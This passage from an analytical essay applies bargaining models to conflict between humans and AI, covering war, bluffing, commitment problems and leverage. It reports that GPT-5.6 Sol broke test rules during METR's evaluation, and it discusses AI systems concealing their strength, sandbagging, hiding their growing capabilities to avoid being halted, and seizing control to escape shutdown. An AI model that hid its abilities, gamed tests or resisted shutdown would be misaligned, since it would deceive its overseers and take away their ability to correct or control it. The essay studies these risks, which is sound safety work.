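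qΔ > (1 − q)C, or equivalently q > C / (C + Δ).

These hypothetical cases show that the wider the gap in power between a weak AI and a strong one, the less sure humans need to be before they gamble.

| | Weak AI's chance of winning | Strong AI's chance of winning | Both sides' war costs (C) | Humans gamble if the chance of a weak AI exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | 40% | 60% | 0.2 | 50% |
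| Wide range | 15% | 85% | 0.2 | 22% |
| Wide range, ruinous war | 15% | 85% | 1.1 | 61% |

Suppose humans think there is a 30 percent chance that the AI is weak. With the narrow range, they make the safe offer and there is no war. With the wide range, the safe offer would give them 0.25, while the low offer would give them 0.32 on average. So they make the low offer, even though it has a 70 percent chance of leading to war.

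In the last row, humans lose 1.0 by going to war instead of 0.1, because defeat would take much more from them than the thing in dispute. If there is a 30 percent chance that the AI is weak, they go back to the safe offer. Greater uncertainty about an AI's strength therefore makes war more likely only if humans think they could survive losing.

A wide range also increases the gain from bluffing. A weak AI that passes as strong gains Δ, which is 0.7 in the wide case and 0.2 in the narrow one. If humans catch half of all bluffs, the penalty must be at least Δ to deter bluffing. In the wide case, a weak AI would get only 0.05 from an honest deal, so cancelling the deal would be far too small a penalty.

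A strong AI gets 0.75 in the wide case whether or not humans recognise its strength, because it can accept the safe offer or refuse the low one and fight. So it loses nothing by hiding its strength, and even a small advantage from surprise would make hiding worthwhile.

This last result depends on humans making the only offer. A strong AI that could make demands would often want humans to know it was strong. Sechser warns in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that small changes to the rules can change what a bargaining model predicts. However, he notes that a well-known model with counteroffers leads to the same opening offer.

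### Three estimates of one model's ability

People can be very uncertain about an AI system's ability even if it hides nothing. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performs software tasks by estimating its 50 percent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

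Sol broke the rules of the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR normally counts rule-breaking attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

Even the individual estimates were imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 11.3-hour figure ran from 5 to 40 hours. For the 71-hour figure it ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, because excluding the rule-breaking attempts left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR had estimated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a much narrower range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

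METR doesn't consider any of the three figures for Sol a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI shared. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's figure and lower than Claude Mythos's. This evidence makes the highest figure implausible, though some of it came from OpenAI, which made the model being tested.

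These estimates can't be used as values of w in the offer model because they measure the length of software tasks. Task length is no easier to convert into a chance of winning a conflict than a benchmark score is. A system that could do nearly seven weeks of a programmer's work might still be easy to defeat if people controlled every computer it ran on.

Shared uncertainty doesn't cause war in the model. Suppose the AI in the wide case knew no more than humans did, and both thought there was a 30 percent chance that it was weak. Both would put its chance of winning at 64 percent, so it would accept any share above 0.54, and humans would have no reason to gamble. The danger arises when the AI knows whether it is weak but its developer has only a wide range of estimates.

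### Why strong states' threats often fail

In the offer model, people gamble because they might get away with giving a weak AI very little. Powerful states have taken similar gambles with weaker ones. In 1939 Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a German attack, and demanded that Finland give up a naval base, several islands and land near the border. Soviet negotiators pointed to a map and repeatedly asked, "would you perhaps give up this island?" As Sechser tells it, the Finns saw that the Soviets were trying to find out what they would settle for, and refused to cooperate.

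Stalin thought the Finns would not dare to fight, so he barely reduced his demands. The Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. After more than three months of fighting, Finland gave up more land than Stalin had originally asked for, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

Sechser argues that military power encourages states to make larger and riskier demands, so their threats may fail more often. The offer model gives a similar result if power reduces a side's losses from war. In the narrow case, suppose humans' losses from war fall from 0.1 to 0.02 while the AI's stay at 0.1. Humans then gamble if they see a 38 percent chance that the AI is weak, whereas before they needed a 50 percent chance.

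A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva criticises a dataset in which military threats are more likely to succeed when the state making them is militarily weaker than its opponent. The writer finds it hard to believe that weakness is an asset. Weak states may succeed more often because they ask for less, as Sechser's argument suggests. Raw success rates don't show whether a stronger state would do worse with the same demand.

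Other explanations for these failures concern what the weaker state expects if it gives in. The *Introduction for Coercion, Survival, and War* argues that powerful states sometimes demand so much that conceding would endanger the weaker state. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) adds that giving in can create a reputation for weakness, which invites further demands. The powerful state could make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return, but powerful states tend to underestimate how much the weaker state values its reputation.

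Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro offer a simpler explanation in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. A threat works only if the target also believes that it will be left alone once it complies. Greater power makes the threat more believable but makes that assurance less believable. Saddam Hussein, for example, had little reason to cooperate with the United States in 2002 if it was going to overthrow him anyway. In 2003 Libya's ruler, Gadhafi, dismantled his nuclear programme after asking for and receiving an American promise not to push for regime change. The United States took part in a military intervention against his government in 2011.

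To test their theory, Cebul and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans about an imaginary dispute with China. When they described China as more powerful, people found its threats more believable and its promises of restraint less so. A history of Chinese restraint made the promises more credible. Leaders in a real dispute, with more information and more at stake, might react differently.

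At present the developer is usually the stronger side. It can easily threaten to retrain a model that won't reveal what it is hiding, but it is harder for the developer to convince the model that it won't be retrained if it confesses. Cebul and colleagues' explanation applies well here, because it requires only that the model expects to suffer whether or not it complies. The argument in *Goliath's Curse* is less certain to apply, because it also requires the model to care how humans will treat it, or its other copies, in later disputes.

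### When one side is getting stronger

In all of these cases, each side's strength is fixed. If one side's strength is rising, war can start even when neither side is hiding anything. Goldstein considers two rounds of bargaining, where the winner of a war in the first round also takes what is at stake in the second.

Suppose each of two rounds has a prize worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting a war. Humans have a 70 percent chance of winning now but only a 10 percent chance later. War now is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to them. If they keep the peace, the AI can give them at most the whole prize in the first round. In the second, it will give them no more than 0.2, because it could expect 0.8 from fighting. Peace is worth at most 1.2 to humans, so they attack.

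Both sides would do better with a binding deal than with war. War is worth 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the AI, so it would accept a total of 0.6 and leave humans 1.4. But humans would have to receive at least 0.4 of that 1.4 in the second round, when the AI would no longer have a reason to hand it over. This is a commitment problem, and political scientists call the resulting attack a preventive war. Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons.

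A smaller shift in power might not cause a war. If humans' later chance were 30 percent instead of 10, the AI could give them up to 0.4 in the second round. Peace would then be worth up to 1.4, more than war. Goldstein cites Fearon's finding that rational parties can often keep bargaining successfully if power changes gradually.

Compromise is harder when the thing in dispute would change the balance of power. In 1967, whoever held the Golan Heights would have had a military advantage. Goldstein thinks a dispute over whether an AI may improve itself would be similar, since letting it improve a little would also let it become a little more powerful.

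*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI's decision whether to fight. In one example, an AI gains 1 unit at each step it keeps running, values each step 1 percent less than the one before, and has a 1 percent chance of being shut down at each step. Cooperating is worth about 50 units to it. Seizing control is worth 99 units minus the cost of doing so, so the AI fights if that cost is below about 49. Humans who can work this out will try to shut it down before it attacks.

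Saklakov concludes that there can be no stable peace if the AI loses nothing by fighting. In his model, though, if humans could convince the AI that they would never shut it down, cooperating would be worth 100 and seizing control at most 99, so a believable promise would be enough to keep the peace. But humans would want to keep the power to break that promise.

He also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If failure meant being shut down, the AI would need a better than 51 percent chance of success even if the attempt itself caused it no losses. A system that doubted its strength would therefore be more likely to cooperate.

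### Hiding to buy time

In the two-round example, humans attack because they expect the AI to become stronger. If the AI can persuade them that the balance will stay at 70 to 30, they have no reason to attack. The AI could then give up the whole prize in the first round and still get at least 0.8 in the second, compared with 0.5 from a war now. Boasting about its growth would provoke the attack, so the AI does better to hide it and accept worse terms today in exchange for time to become stronger.

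An AI could mislead its developer about its future capabilities without hiding its present ones. It might perform honestly on every test and conceal only something that would let it improve quickly, such as a better training method. The developer could then know exactly what the system can do today and still be badly wrong about what it will be able to do next year.

Concessions from such an AI are hard to interpret. It might accept poor terms because it is weak, because it has no wish to fight or because it is waiting. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was fairly open and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

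Neither honesty about strength nor better tests of the AI's abilities would prevent the war in the two-round example. Both sides know the odds in each round, and humans attack because they can't rely on the AI to pay them later.

Deception still matters if the AI hides the shift in power itself, because humans can't act on a shift they don't know about. Revealing the shift might cause a conflict that the deception had been preventing, at least for a time.

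Humans might be able to halt the AI's development instead of fighting. In Mohseni's model, halting preserves the existing deal, and humans choose it if they expect less from the next one. Suppose they now get 0.7 out of a total of 1 each round. Further development would triple the total to 3, but they expect to get only a fifth of that, or 0.6. They therefore halt, although both sides would have been better off with further development and an enforceable promise to give humans 1 each round.

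Mohseni thinks such promises are most likely to work if people arrange them early, while they can still halt the AI. A later arrangement would have to bind a system that might outwit whoever enforced it. Humans also have to know when to halt the AI, and in Mohseni's sandbagging game the capable systems hide their abilities to keep humans from knowing this.

### How fast the balance might shift

Goldstein expects a large and possibly sudden rise in AI power for three reasons.

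- **Scaling laws.** Researchers have found that language models make fewer errors as developers increase their training data and computing power, and the improvement follows a predictable curve. Companies have a financial reason to keep spending.
- **Emergent capabilities.** Larger models have sometimes suddenly become able to do tasks at which smaller ones scored almost nothing.
- **Recursive self-improvement.** AI systems may help to build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round of improvement.

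The scaling laws also give a reason to expect limits. Each improvement of similar size requires several times as much data and computing power as the one before, and these take money and time to obtain. The laws predict a model's errors in predicting text, which is very different from predicting military power.

Sudden jumps in test scores may exaggerate how sudden the underlying progress is. Suppose a task has ten steps and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time passes about 11 percent of such tasks. If it gradually improves to 95 percent per step, it passes about 60 percent, more than five times as many. In a conflict, though, only finishing the whole task might matter, so the jump could still be real in practice.

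METR's estimates are consistent with fast growth. Its lowest estimate for Sol was about four times its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, in November 2025. But the ranges of the two estimates overlap slightly, so these two results alone can't rule out no growth. They also allow a 32-fold increase. The trend across many models is better evidence than a comparison of any two, and METR relied on that trend when it judged how capable Sol was.

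In June 2026, METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research. That is evidence that there was no self-sustaining loop at that time, but it doesn't show how far away one was. OpenAI has since replaced Sol with a more capable model.

An AI system's power could also grow more slowly than its abilities. A model can get better at programming in a few months, while power stations and chip factories take years to build. Humans can use AI systems to strengthen their own defences. Whether slow construction and stronger defences keep the balance of power steady depends on whether humans can rely on the AI systems defending them.

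### Promising restraint before gaining power

A party that is about to become much stronger could try to reassure the others. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could do this if other countries feared it was about to build AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. Their paper is about rival governments, but an AI system whose power was growing would face much the same difficulties in reassuring humans.

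When a government expects its power to grow greatly and soon, today's sacrifices look small next to tomorrow's gains. Suppose it would gain 100 by using its new power against a rival. It would willingly give up 20 to look peaceful until it had that power, so the sacrifice doesn't show that it is peaceful. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. It weakens costly signals because aggressive governments are willing to send them too.

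A government could instead accept a penalty that would apply only if it broke its promise. In the example, the penalty would have to be more than 100, and someone would have to be able to impose it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States if it had become as powerful as they feared.

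The other difficulty, called the type shift problem, is that a party's aims can change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may lose the next election, or may feel differently once victory looks easy. The problem is more severe for AI systems, because a developer can replace or retrain a model within months and no one has seen how any model behaves with overwhelming power.

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a measure that makes an attack difficult or impossible, so that no one has to judge the potential attacker's motives. For an AI system, this might mean running only on computers that people can disconnect. As with an off-switch, people would need to build such limits before the system was strong enough to refuse them.

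Patell and Guest think complete reassurance would be very difficult if a rival were certain that the United States was about to gain an overwhelming advantage. A real rival would probably be less certain. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that such an advantage is possible, an even chance that the United States would then get it, and an even chance that the United States would then use it to attack. The rival would put the overall chance of an attack at 12.5 percent. If better evidence of American intentions halved the last of the three chances, the overall chance would fall to about 6 percent, which might be low enough to keep the rival from starting a preventive war.

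Partial reassurance could help an AI system too. Humans might tolerate a small risk from a useful system, even if it can't prove it would never turn on them. But a dangerous system would gain more from the extra time than a safe one would, so humans should be wary of reassurances based only on good behaviour so far.

### When humans have little left to bargain with

Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power, because the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap in power widens. In the offer model, an AI that is certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting would have no need to bluff or hide. It would refuse any share much below the whole prize. Humans would still rather surrender than fight, so a peaceful deal exists, but it leaves them with almost nothing.

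Mohseni asks at what point a peaceful deal leaves humans worse off than they were before AI existed. If the AI doesn't care about human welfare, a deal can leave them better off only if

x < (1 − θ) + γ.

x is the share of resources humans need to be as well off as before, and 1 − θ is the fraction of the AI's output that depends on people. γ is the damage people could do to the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources. Humans' leverage comes from 1 − θ and γ.

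Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. In the version of the model Mohseni uses for calculations, humans need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before, so x is 0.20. If 15 percent of the AI's output depends on humans and they could destroy another 10 percent, their leverage is 0.25, which is enough. Suppose the AI then becomes ten times as productive but humans can do no more damage than before. That damage is only 1 percent of what the AI can now produce. Their leverage falls to 0.16, below the 0.20 they need, so no deal the AI would accept can leave them as well off as before.

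Leverage makes a good deal possible but doesn't guarantee one. An AI with much greater bargaining power could pay humans only enough to keep them working, even if it depended on them completely. Mohseni also assumes without proof that AI systems will need people less as they become more capable. New kinds of human work might keep appearing, which would let people keep some of their leverage.

One objection is that economic growth could let humans meet their needs with a small share of resources. If AI made resources a hundred times as productive, humans would need only 1 percent of them, and a leverage of 0.16 would be plenty. Mohseni accepts that growth helps, but an AI that neither needs nor fears people has no selfish reason to leave them even 1 percent. Mohseni also agrees that such an AI might leave people alone if it didn't want anything they had, but notes that an AI with open-ended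 goals would probably want their land and energy.

Leverage may also belong to only a few people. If several countries can supply the chips an AI needs, the AI can make them compete until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A single supplier, or a group of suppliers that bargained together, could get much more, but would not have to share the gains with everyone else.

An AI system could also misrepresent how much it needs people. It might exaggerate its independence to get better terms, or hide that independence so that humans don't halt its development while they still can. Mohseni recommends monitoring what AI can do and how far it still relies on human labour, chips and power supplies. Monitoring this reliance may be easier than testing for hidden abilities, because a chip factory that can run without human workers is large and hard to move, as Khrushchev's missile sites were.
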